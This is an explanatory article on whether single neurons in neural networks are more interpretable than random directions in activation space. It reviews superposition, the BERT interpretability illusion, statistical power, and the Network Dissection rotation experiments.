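# Are individual neurons more interpretable than random directions in activation space?

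## Neurons, directions and rotations of a layer

A neural network passes its input through a sequence of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous one. Each position in such a list is a neuron. To find out what these numbers stand for, researchers have often studied one neuron at a time, collecting the inputs on which its value is highest and looking for what they have in common. This practice assumes that a single neuron is more useful to inspect than an arbitrary mixture of neurons. The evidence for that assumption is divided. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported no difference between neurons and random mixtures, while Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, found that randomly mixing the neurons of one image-model layer cut the number of distinct visual concepts matched to the layer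 by 80%.

Whether neurons are special or arbitrary axes determines which research methods make sense. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* that if neurons are arbitrary axes, studying single neurons recovers nothing that studying random mixtures would not. Methods that ignore the choice of axes, however, discard real structure if neurons are special.

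### Reading a neuron and reading a direction

For an input x, a layer's activation vector f(x) lists the values of all its neurons. With n neurons, f(x) is a point in an n-dimensional activation space. A direction in this space is given by a unit vector v, a list of n weights whose squares add up to 1. The direction's activation is the inner product ⟨f(x), v⟩, which multiplies each neuron's value by its weight and adds up the results. Neuron i is the special case where v is the basis vector e_i, which has a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else, so ⟨f(x), e_i⟩ is the neuron's value. Szegedy and colleagues used this common form for neurons and random directions, and looked at the images that made the inner product largest for each.

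A convolutional network slides the same small filters across an image. In such a network, "neuron" means a whole channel, the output of one filter at every position. Each position in the image has its own activation vector, with one entry per channel.

This example uses an invented layer of three neurons, three photographs, and the direction v = (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). The squares of v's weights, 4/9, 1/9 and 4/9, add up to 1, so v has length 1.

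| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Direction v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph A | 3.0 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Photograph B | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Photograph C | 1.5 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

For photograph A the direction's value is 2/3 × 3.0 − 1/3 × 0.6 + 2/3 × 1.5 = 2.8. We can sort the photographs by the last column just as we can by any other, but the order differs. Photograph A ranks first for neuron 1, while C ranks first for the direction v. Photograph B has a value of −1 for v, which none of these neurons could output because their activation function, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero.

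To draw a random direction in a layer of n neurons, one samples n numbers independently from a normal distribution and divides them by the length of the resulting vector. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, explain that this procedure favours no orientation because the distribution of the samples stays the same when the axes are rotated. In a large layer, the resulting direction mixes many neurons, with a typical weight of about 1/√n on each, or roughly 0.06 for 256 neurons.

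### Why a rotation loses no information

A random rotation replaces all n neurons of a layer with n random directions at once. It is a square matrix Q whose rows are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and the entries of Qf(x) are the activations of those directions. Bau and colleagues produced theirs by filling a 256 × 256 matrix with normally distributed numbers and applying the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which takes the columns in turn and makes them perpendicular and of length 1. With the right sign convention, every rotation of the 256-dimensional space is then equally likely.

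For the three-neuron layer, let the rows of Q be (2/3, −1/3, 2/3), (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). Multiplying photograph A's neuron values, (3.0, 0.6, 1.5), by Q gives (2.8, 1.9, 0.4). Multiplying the result by the transpose Qᵀ, which is Q with its rows and columns swapped, gives back (3.0, 0.6, 1.5) exactly.

The rest of the network can do this undoing by itself. Call the whole network g(f(x)), where g stands for all the layers after the one under study. Let r = Qf(x) be the rotated activations, and define a new function g′(r) = g(Qᵀr). Then

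g′(Qf(x)) = g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x)),

because QᵀQ is the identity matrix. The output is the same for every input. The change to the next layer is small: its weights absorb the rotation. Suppose a neuron in the next layer has the weights (1, −1, 0), so that photograph A contributes 3.0 − 0.6 = 2.4. After the rotation the corresponding weights are (1, 0, −1), and the contribution is 2.8 − 0.4 = 2.4.

Rotations are useful as an experiment because they can change how many of a layer's coordinates match a human concept without changing the accuracy the layer supports. Bau and colleagues concluded that interpretability must therefore be measured separately from performance. De Varda and colleagues point out that a rotation also preserves the distances between the activations for different inputs, so the standard measures for comparing two networks' representations, which are built on those distances,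 cannot detect it.

The argument covers a rotation of the layer's output, after the ReLU. It does not cover a rotation before the ReLU, because the ReLU acts on each coordinate separately and its effect depends on which coordinates are used. For example, photograph B has the neuron values (0, 3, 0), which a second ReLU would leave unchanged. Its rotated values are (−1, 2, 2), and a ReLU would turn the −1 into 0 and lose part of the signal.

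### Which layers have neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a basis privileged when something about the architecture, typically an activation function, makes its directions different from all others. They give word embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent its vocabulary, as an example without a privileged basis. Applying any invertible linear transformation to the embeddings and its inverse to the weights that follow would change the coordinates but leave the model's behavior the same. Elhage, Hume and colleagues usually reserve the word "neuron" for privileged bases.

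A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, contains both kinds of space. Its residual stream is a vector to which every block adds its output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes the stream after block i as r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i), where a is the output of attention, which moves information between words, and m is the output of the feed-forward part, or MLP. Every block takes its input from the stream through one linear map and adds its output through another. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) observes that one could therefore rotate the stream, and all the matrices that map into and out of it, without changing the model's behaviour. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah later did this to a trained model, after replacing its normalisation step with one that treats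 all rotations alike, and the loss barely changed.

The MLP, or feed-forward part, expands the stream's vector into a list typically four times as long, applies the activation function to each entry, and projects the result back down to the width of the stream. The MLP neurons are the entries after the activation function and before the projection. Arora and colleagues treat these neurons as a privileged basis, and treat the projected output m as a vector space without one.

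### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Even in a privileged basis, a neuron may be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated kinds of input. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They found no shared property that would explain the combination.

Superposition is one explanation of such neurons. In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction. Superposition means that a layer stores more features than it has neurons, along directions that are not all perpendicular. A space of n dimensions has at most n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n.

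*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a layer of two neurons represents three features along unit vectors at 120° to one another, so the inner product of any two is −1/2. If one feature is present with strength t, the readings along the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, which leaves the correct value for each feature. If all three features are present with equal strength, the vectors cancel, and no method can distinguish this input from one with no features. The arrangement is therefore useful only when features seldom occur together.

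Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though. Shi and colleagues take two features stored along two neurons and rotate them by 45°. Each feature used to set one neuron to 1 and now sets both to about 0.71 in size. Both neurons have become polysemantic, but the feature directions are still perpendicular, and rotating back recovers both features. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes an opposite arrangement, in which 100 neurons each represent one feature of Python code and one of romance novels. This is superposition, because 100 neurons represent 200 features, but no feature is spread over several neurons. These neurons are polysemantic but still much purer than random directions, because each carries only two features, while a random mixture of the 100 neurons carries a little of all 200.

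### Three properties that come apart

People who call neurons special may mean that the architecture singles out the neuron basis, that the network's learned features lie along that basis, or that individual neurons seem meaningful to human readers and score well on automatic measures of interpretability. Each of these claims can be true without the next being true, and later comparisons of neurons with random directions test different ones.

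An architecture can make a layer's neurons a privileged basis, but the learned features may still not align with them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues treat a privileged basis as the minimum condition for asking whether neurons are interpretable, and say that features often fail to align with it. One reason is superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives another. A small ReLU network can multiply two numbers x and y by approximating (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and subtracting the second from the first. Its neurons then respond to x + y and x − y, so a researcher who varies x and y one at a time will see neurons that appear to mix two unrelated quantities, though the post concedes that the sum and difference could be considered the real features. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, reports that randomly chosen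 MLP neurons were typically active in several unrelated contexts, even though MLP neurons have a privileged basis. That finding comes from people reading examples, so it is only indirect evidence about whether features align with neurons.

A neuron can also be aligned with a feature and still be hard to interpret. Elhage, Hume and colleagues imagine that AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, has found a chemical structure that matters for folding but that no chemist yet recognises. A neuron devoted to it would be perfectly aligned but would look like noise. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post imagines a reader with little knowledge of thermodynamics who inspects a direction that tracks entropy. It rises both when a system warms and when two gases mix, so the reader wrongly calls it polysemantic. Automatic scores have the same weakness. Bau and colleagues matched neurons against a fixed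 collection of labelled images, and they acknowledge that a neuron for a concept missing from the collection would score badly. Olah and colleagues report that many InceptionV1 neurons were mysterious to them at first but turned out to have simple explanations. One family of these neurons detects fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other.

Something like alignment with individual coordinates can also appear where the architecture gives no reason for it. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah examined the residual stream of a language model with 200 million parameters, where theory predicts that no coordinate should stand out. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates took extreme values. They also measured the kurtosis of the activations, which describes how heavy a distribution's tails are and should be 3 if features point in random directions. It was far higher, but fell to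 almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. They ruled out the normalisation step and rounding errors, and suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately. A follow-up post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that the effect disappears when plain gradient descent replaces Adam. Neither result shows that the extreme coordinates represent anything a person would recognise.

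### Two hypotheses

In the remaining, troublesome combination, neurons could look meaningful to readers only because almost any direction does, even though the network's features have no particular relation to neurons. Bau and colleagues stated this as the first of two rival hypotheses, in which interpretable concepts appear in most directions of activation space and there is nothing to learn from neurons in particular. Their alternative is that interpretable directions are unusual, and that neurons are interpretable because training settles on a special basis in which single neurons line up with meaningful factors.

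Randomly rotating a layer can test whether most directions are meaningful or neurons are special. If most directions are meaningful, the rotation should change which concepts the layer's coordinates match but leave the number of matched concepts about the same. If neurons are special, that number should fall. In 2017 Bau and colleagues called the "most directions" view the default assumption, based on the 2013 result of Szegedy and colleagues. Both views are still discussed, for example in *Probing the Probes* (2025), which contrasts that result with the idea of a privileged basis without treating either as refuted.

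The two hypotheses leave out a case that superposition makes quite likely, in which meaningful directions are rare and most neurons are not among them. Neurons and random directions would then be equally hard to interpret, and the difference between them alone could not distinguish this case from the "most directions" hypothesis, which also predicts a tie.

De Varda and colleagues compared the original axes of 12 language models with randomly rotated axes and with the best rotation an optimiser could find for a given target. One target was another language model. For each of its neurons, they picked the single best-correlated axis, then checked the correlation on held-out sentences. The average was 0.27 for the original axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation, a small gap that appeared in all 12 pairs of models. The original axes also beat random ones at matching human brain recordings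 and linguistic features such as grammatical well-formedness, but the best rotation did better than both in essentially every comparison. Agreement between two models shows that an axis recurs, but not that it has a meaning anyone can name, a distinction de Varda and colleagues also make. They describe the overall result as "partially canonical", meaning that the axes are not arbitrary but are also not the ones an interpreter would choose.

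## Reading the examples that most excite a neuron or a random direction

The "most directions" view grew out of work by Szegedy and colleagues, who studied image models by reading the inputs that activate a direction most strongly. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues applied this method to a language model under stricter conditions in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). Both groups found that people see meaning in random directions about as readily as in neurons. The 2021 paper's explanation is that the top examples of almost any direction tend to resemble one another, which weakens the method itself.

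### The method step by step

The researcher chooses a direction v, which may be a neuron or a random direction, then runs a set of inputs through the network and records the activation ⟨f(x), v⟩ for each. These inputs are normally held out, meaning that the network did not see them in training. The researcher keeps the inputs with the highest activations, often about ten, and a person tries to name a property that they share. If there is one, the researcher takes it to be what the direction detects.

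That last inference relies on very few examples. In a corpus of 164,246 sentences, the size of one of the corpora below, ten sentences are 0.006% of the ranking. The method does not check whether sentences further down also have the property, or whether thousands of other sentences with the property have low activations. It also returns ten inputs for every direction, even a meaningless one, so the reader needs to know how often ten inputs share a property by chance.

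To compare neurons with random directions fairly, researchers need a rule for when a set of examples counts as meaningful, a baseline of randomly drawn sets of inputs, and readers who do not know which kind of set they are looking at.

### Handwritten digits and photographs

Szegedy and colleagues used none of these safeguards. Their first experiment used a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, with the MNIST test set as the held-out inputs. They printed four rows of about ten digits for neurons and four for random directions, and captioned each row. The captions for the neurons are "lower round stroke", "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", "left, upper round stroke" and "diagonal straight stroke". The captions for the random directions are "upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke", "lower left loop", "round top stroke"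 and "right, upper round stroke". A reader could not sort these captions into neurons and random directions without being told which was which, and one caption in each group joins two descriptions with "or".

The second experiment repeated the comparison on AlexNet, an image classifier, using the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Again, the rows seemed meaningful for both single neurons and random directions. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that "the natural basis is not better than a random basis" for inspecting a layer. This made them doubt that networks separate the factors of variation in their inputs into individual coordinates, and they suggested that most of the semantic information is in the space of activations as a whole.

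The evidence for this is the printed rows of images. The researchers gave no score and didn't report how many directions they inspected or how many looked meaningful. The caption writers knew which rows came from neurons. No row shows randomly chosen digits or photographs, so readers can't tell how much similarity to expect by chance. This matters a great deal on MNIST, which has only ten kinds of digit. One random direction's row is all 2s, and 2s have a loop at the lower left whichever direction selected them. A network trained to tell digits apart gives similar activation vectors to images of the same digit, so the top examples for almost any direction are likely to contain only one or two kinds of digit. The experiment shows that coherent top examples don't prove a neuron is special, but it cannot show that neurons and random directions are equally interpretable. Bau and colleagues later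 found that some rotated units look coherent to the eye but match labelled concepts less well.

Szegedy and colleagues also cautioned that looking at top images gives some insight into the layer's behaviour on a particular subset of inputs but does not explain its behaviour on the rest.

### Sentences, with a control group

Bolukbasi and colleagues used BERT-base, a language model from 2018, without further training. BERT places a marker token in front of every input, and researchers often use the final-layer vector at that token to represent the whole sentence. This vector has 768 coordinates, and no activation function acts on it, so the coordinates are neurons only in a loose sense.

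They computed the vector for 624,712 sentences from four corpora: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels. For a randomly chosen neuron or a random direction, they ranked the sentences of one corpus by activation and kept the top ten. They also made sets of ten sentences picked at random.

Annotators then looked at one set of ten sentences at a time. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-activating or random. The description of the blinding does not cover whether annotators could tell neurons from random directions. A pattern was any property shared by at least three of the ten sentences, either structural, such as equal length, or lexical, such as some variant of the phrase "coat of arms". Two annotators judged each set, and it counted as meaningful if both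 found a pattern, even if they found different ones.

| Corpus | Sentences | Neurons | Random directions | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 164,246 | 3 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| Wikipedia, question answering | 58,645 | 8 of 8 | 10 of 12 | 2 of 9 |
| Wikipedia, random sample | 203,736 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 9 |
| Online novels | 198,085 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
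| All | 624,712 | 20 of 25 (80%) | 27 of 33 (82%) | 4 of 29 (14%) |

Annotators found far more patterns in top-activating sentences than in random ones, with no visible difference between neurons and random directions. The patterns were also about the same size for both, covering an average of 6.80 of the ten sentences for neurons and 6.89 for random directions, compared with 5.05 for random sentences.

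At least one of the two annotators found a pattern in 22 of the 25 neuron sets, all 33 random-direction sets and 15 of the 29 sets of random sentences. A single annotator could therefore report a pattern in up to about half of the sets of random sentences, so researchers who read top examples without a second reader should expect many false discoveries.

The counts for the separate corpora add up to 25, 33 and 29, so each case is one set of ten sentences from one corpus. There may be fewer than 25 distinct neurons if some appear with more than one corpus.

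### Neuron 221

The study's other finding came from looking at the same neuron in several corpora. The Quora questions that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs, including ones by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. A reader who saw only these questions would conclude that the neuron encodes song titles, or perhaps the way such questions are phrased.

The top sentences from the Wikipedia question-answering corpus were unrelated to the meaning of songs. All three that the paper quotes begin with a date. One is about Everton football club's talks over a new stadium in 2006, one about an RAF pilot who rammed a German bomber in 1940, and one about a newsletter from the manager of the band Queen in 2010. From these sentences alone, a reader might conclude that the neuron responds to historical events or to sentences that begin with a date. In the top sentences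 from the novels, a character takes an object out of a bag or clothing, such as a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket, or a walkie-talkie from a coat.

Each of these three interpretations is convincing on its own, but they are incompatible with one another. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, and report that neuron 221 is not unusual. After merging patterns that meant the same thing, they found an average of about 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. If top examples revealed a neuron's single true meaning, the average would be close to 1.

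This result changes how to interpret the tie between 80% and 82%. Annotators found that neither neurons nor random directions kept their meaning when the corpus changed, at least for many of the directions they examined. The tie therefore doesn't show that random directions have the stable meanings that neurons are supposed to have.

### Why the extremes of any direction look alike

The explanation starts from a property of the activation vectors. Networks tend to give similar vectors to inputs with similar meaning, and an input's activation along a direction cannot change much when its vector changes little. For any unit vector v and any two inputs x and x′,

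|⟨f(x), v⟩ − ⟨f(x′), v⟩| ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖.

The difference between two activations is at most the distance between the two vectors. If a question about song lyrics ranks first, its close neighbours, which are mostly other questions about song lyrics, must have high activations too. This bound holds for every direction, not only for neurons.

An invented example makes the effect concrete. Suppose that the sentences of a corpus lie in a plane and fall into four themes. The centres of the themes are 4 units from the origin, at right angles to one another like the points of a compass, and every sentence is within 1 unit of its theme's centre. Draw any direction, and let θ be the angle between it and the nearest centre, which is at most 45°. The activation at that centre is 4 cos θ, and at the next-nearest centre it is 4 sin θ. All sentences of the nearest theme outrank all other sentences if

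4 cos θ − 1 > 4 sin θ + 1,

which is true for angles below about 24°. That is the case for 54% of all directions. For the remaining 46%, the top ten come from at most two themes, provided that each theme has at least ten sentences. A person who read the top ten for randomly drawn directions would find a clear theme more than half of the time, although none of these directions means anything to the network.

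If a second corpus has four different themes and its sentences occupy a different part of the space, the same direction will again select whichever theme lies farthest along it. There is no reason to expect this theme to be related to the one from the first corpus. The top examples will look coherent in both corpora but share a different theme in each, as they did for neuron 221.

BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions and cover many more than four themes, so the real top ten need not come from one theme. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore tested both parts of the explanation. To test whether each corpus occupies its own region, they trained a linear classifier to tell which corpus a sentence came from, which it did with high accuracy. They also compared the activations of the top ten sentences between pairs of corpora. Across all neurons, the two ranges of activations overlapped in 38% of cases.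 In the other 62%, all of the top ten sentences from one corpus had higher activations than any from the other.

To test for clustering, the paper computed each top-activating sentence's inner products with three groups of sentences: its ten nearest neighbours, the other top-activating sentences, and ten random ones. If the top examples simply form a neighbourhood, the inner products for the first two groups should be similar. The overlap between those two groups, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.026 for directions that annotators had found meaningful and 0.010 for the others (p = 0.0004). It was higher for the meaningful directions in all four corpora, but the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in only two. The paper concludes that the patterns come primarily from local geometry. However, an overlap of 0.026 is small, and it supports the more modest claim that sets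 of sentences that look meaningful are more like neighbourhoods than sets that do not.

A related cause is that some inputs are extreme in many directions at once. One of the Quora questions, about a Snoop Dogg lyric, was a top example for 56 of the 768 neurons. The 1% of questions farthest from the rest made up 48% of all top examples. Because the same few questions kept coming up, several neurons appeared to respond to nested quotation marks and several others to maths equations. This explains only part of the illusion, which persisted after the researchers removed the most distant 1%, and then the most distant 10%, of sentences.

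The last cause is the annotators. Among the six who took part, the number of patterns reported per direction ranged from 0.56 to 1.6, so some of the patterns probably depend more on the annotator than on the sentences.

Some directions in BERT's activation space do mean the same thing in all four corpora tested, in the sense that a common word becomes steadily more frequent along them. For every neuron, the researchers divided the sentences of a corpus into five equal groups by activation and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each group. In a single corpus, the count rose or fell steadily from group to group for 23% to 30% of all pairs of neuron and token. The chance rate is 1.7%, because only 2 of the 120 possible orders of five groups are steady. Only 1.9% of pairs had a steady trend in all four corpora, but that is still much more than chance would produce. The tokens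 with the most such trends were quotation marks and words such as "can", "is" and "was". Reading a neuron's top ten sentences would hardly reveal a trend of this kind, because quotation marks and "can" appear in all sorts of sentences. The reported test covers only neurons, so it does not show whether random directions have fewer such trends.

### How large a gap the BERT study could have missed

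A tie between 80% and 82% can mean that two things are equal, or that the sample was too small to separate them. Shi and colleagues note that the 2021 paper reports no confidence intervals, but its counts are enough to calculate one. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of meaningful sets among n₁ neuron sets and n₂ random-direction sets, the standard error of the difference is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂) = √(0.80 × 0.20/25 + 0.82 × 0.18/33) ≈ 0.104.

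A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or roughly 20 percentage points, either way. The observed difference is 2 points in favour of random directions, so the data are compatible with an advantage of up to about 22 points for random directions or up to about 19 points for neurons.

The study also had limited room to find a difference, since neurons can be better by at most 18 points if random directions already have patterns 82% of the time. Even if both annotators had found a pattern in all 25 neuron sets, an exact test of 25 out of 25 against 27 out of 33 would have given p ≈ 0.03, which is only just significant. A study would need about 175 sets of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 82% to 92%. These calculations treat the sets as independent. If several sets came from one neuron, or the same unusual sentences appeared in many sets, the true uncertainty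 is larger.

The comparison with random sentences is much more conclusive, since the gap between 82% and 14% is 68 points, with a margin of error of about 18 points. The study is strong evidence that top-activating sentences look meaningful whatever the direction. It is only weak evidence that neurons have no advantage, because it would probably have missed a moderate one of, say, 10 points.

Pattern sizes are also inconclusive. The average was 6.80 sentences for neurons and 6.89 for random directions. If these averages come from the 20 neuron sets and 27 random-direction sets that had patterns, their standard deviations (2.37 and 2.13) imply a margin of error of about 1.3 sentences on the difference.

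### More than one corpus

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing interpretations on several datasets, and later work has often followed this advice by mixing corpora. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied "next-token" neurons, which raise the probability of one particular next word, and gave two reasons to think the illusion does not affect them. A neuron tied to one word is more likely than others to behave the same way in every context, and the top examples for each neuron came from at least two subsets of the Pile, a large mixture of text datasets. The paper notes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text. The *NeuronScope* system (2026) uses language models to describe neurons with several meanings, based on strongly activating passages from both chatbot conversations and a web corpus.

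Mixing corpora makes a description less likely to fit only one kind of text, but the problem remains if the researcher then takes the top ten examples of the mixture. In the BERT data, the top activations of two corpora did not overlap in 62% of comparisons, and in each of those cases a combined top ten would have come entirely from one corpus. Neuron 221 would then have appeared to have a single clear meaning. Reading the top examples of each corpus separately is safer, because doing so revealed the neuron's three meanings.

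### Below the top of the ranking

Other studies also examined examples that activate a neuron less strongly. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compared examples from the lower, middle and upper parts of selected neurons' activation ranges and found that their content changed with activation strength. In the language model GPT-2, one neuron had partly separate ranges for different concepts, while another had ranges that overlapped completely. These qualitative examples do not show how common either pattern is, but they show how a neuron's top ten examples could reflect only one of its uses.

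The examples that most excite a direction can be too narrow to describe it well, but they can also be the only place where its pattern is clear. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a case of each. It studies latents, the directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, which is a separate small network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few such directions. The researchers had a language model write a description of a latent from examples, then tested how accurately a model could use the description to tell activating text from other text. For one latent, a description written from the top examples alone reached an accuracy of 0.74, against 0.93 for one written from examples across the whole range. For another, related to food, the top examples gave the better description, at 0.89 against 0.54, because the pattern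 was too faint in a random sample.

Researchers have also deliberately manipulated explanations based on the highest activations, according to work cited in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024). That paper proposes explaining the entire range of activations instead. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes the more basic objection that top examples show which inputs occur with a high activation, not what causes it.

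Real text may not come close to a neuron's highest possible activation. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) searched for the input that would activate a BERT neuron most strongly, whether or not it corresponded to a real word. Across 924 neurons, the average activation was 42.5 for these optimised inputs and 1.28 for the most activating word in BERT's vocabulary. The optimised inputs were also unlike any word. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest word was 0.12, while roughly half of the vocabulary has a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2 to an ordinary word such as "sofa". Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the most activating word does not faithfully describe what a neuron encodes. However, BERT only receives real words, so its response to other inputs may not matter for what a neuron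 does in practice. The experiment also used single words rather than sentences. Either way, an example can rank at the top without activating the neuron strongly.

### From looking to predicting

Another way to judge the examples is to test whether they help a person predict which new images will activate the neuron. In the usual test for image models, a participant sees nine images that activate a neuron strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then chooses which of two new images also activates it strongly. Guessing is right half the time. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) describes how to choose the images. With 20 trials per neuron, for instance, the 180 most activating images would serve as examples and the next 20 as the strongly activating test images. The test images therefore also come from very near the top of the ranking, where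 clustering alone should make them resemble the examples.

*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) discusses two such experiments. In both, people made better predictions from real top images than from artificial images optimised to activate the neuron. The paper also points out that one experiment tested people on a selected pair of images, one with extremely high activation and one with extremely low, instead of on random images. People could succeed on such a pair and still have a poor understanding of what the neuron does on typical images.

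*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) defines an interpretability index for a direction as the average similarity between pairs of its five most activating images, according to a standard measure of perceptual similarity. The index can be computed for any direction, whereas the existing data from human participants covered only individual neurons and so could not show whether other directions are more interpretable. In early layers of an image model, the perceptual measure agreed reasonably well with the participants' choices, with an area under the curve of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

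They then applied K-means, an algorithm that groups similar vectors together, to the activations of a layer with 256 neurons. The resulting directions had a higher index than the neurons. They were also easier to predict in a simulated version of the two-image test, even when the test images had less extreme activations. This could mean that the best directions in the layer are not its neurons, but the clustering explanation predicts the same result. K-means looks for groups of images with similar activation vectors, so a direction that points at such a group will have similar top images more or less by design. A high index shows that the layer places similar images together, but not whether later layers use the direction.

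Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, developed a text version of the task that also covers weaker activations. A reader sees five short passages and must pick out the one that does not activate a given latent. The other four all come from the same tenth of the latent's activation range, chosen at random. The researchers served as the readers. Across 56 latents they were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and 78% of the time for the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5, a language model, ranked the latents similarly to the humans, with a correlation of 0.85.

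For a random direction, clustering should help a reader find the intruder among the strongest activations, where neighbouring sentences crowd together. It should help much less in the middle of the range, where sentences on many subjects have similar activations. Comparing neurons with random directions across the whole range could therefore reveal a difference that doesn't appear in the top ten. Paulo and Belrose ran their test on the latents of sparse autoencoders.

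### When the right answer is unknown, and when it is known

Even a network that has learned almost nothing can produce top examples with a clear pattern. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with randomised weights. One variant kept only the trained word embeddings and randomised everything else. For one latent in layer 28 of that model, the top examples all highlight the letters "lat", once inside the web address of the *Los Angeles Times* and once inside "superlativeness". This is plausibly because a random network starts from the same embedding each time a token appears, so it gives related vectors to examples that share the token, whatever its weights. A reader could correctly name what these examples have in common and still learn nothing about what training achieved.

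The opposite test starts from a direction whose meaning the researcher already knows. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues ran this test for 334 concepts in the language model Qwen3.6-27B (*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, 2026). For each concept, they took 48 texts that express it and 48 that do not, subtracted the average activation vector of the second group from that of the first, and used the difference as the concept's direction. They then searched 10 million tokens of web text for the eight passages that best matched the direction, and asked another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to pick the right concept from a list of ten.

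With the top corpus passages, the judge was right in 61.4% of cases (95% interval 56.0% to 66.5%). It was right in 99.4% of cases when it saw labelled texts that expressed the concept, and in 95.8% when it saw passages that a specially trained model had written to match the direction, so the lower score comes from the corpus. The corpus may contain no passage that matches the direction well, in which case the best match is about something else and activates the direction only incidentally. On a second set of 119 directions, for personality traits and opinions, the top corpus passages led to the right answer only 51.3% of the time.

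For these directions, top examples failed to reveal a real meaning in about four out of ten cases, or nearly half for the second set. In BERT, annotators found patterns for 82% of random directions. The directions in Qwen were neither neurons nor random, and the tasks differ, so one cannot combine the two percentages into an error rate. But under this method, a neuron with a real meaning could easily look no more interpretable than a random direction, because the corpus may lack examples of the neuron's meaning while the random direction still picks out a cluster of similar sentences.

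## Counting concept detectors before and after a random rotation

When people read top examples, they each decide what counts as a pattern, and they don't see lower-ranked examples. Bau and colleagues used a fixed rule instead. Their method, Network Dissection, measures how well the parts of an image where a unit is most active overlap with the parts labeled with a concept such as "lamp" or "grass". A layer's score is the number of different concepts that its units match. The rule works for any direction, so the researchers could score both a layer's neurons and a random rotation of them.

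### How Network Dissection scores a unit

The labelled images come from Broden, which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing datasets. Most of the images are labelled pixel by pixel, but texture and scene labels apply to a whole image. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The researchers merged synonyms, dropped concepts with fewer than ten images, and reported a total of 1,197 concepts. Their counts by category (468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 object parts, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours) add up to 1,376, perhaps because some words belong to more than one category.

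For a unit k, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run every Broden image x through the network and record the unit's activation map, which has one value for each position in the image.
2. Find the threshold T_k that only 0.5% of these values exceed, counting all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between neighbouring values with weighted averages.
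4. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map reaches T_k. These pixels are the unit's mask, M_k(x).
5. For every concept c, compare the mask with L_c(x), the set of pixels labelled c.

The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them:

IoU(k, c) = Σₓ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σₓ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|.

The sums include only images that have at least one label from the same category as c. An IoU of 1 means the mask and the labelled pixels are identical, and 0 means they never overlap.

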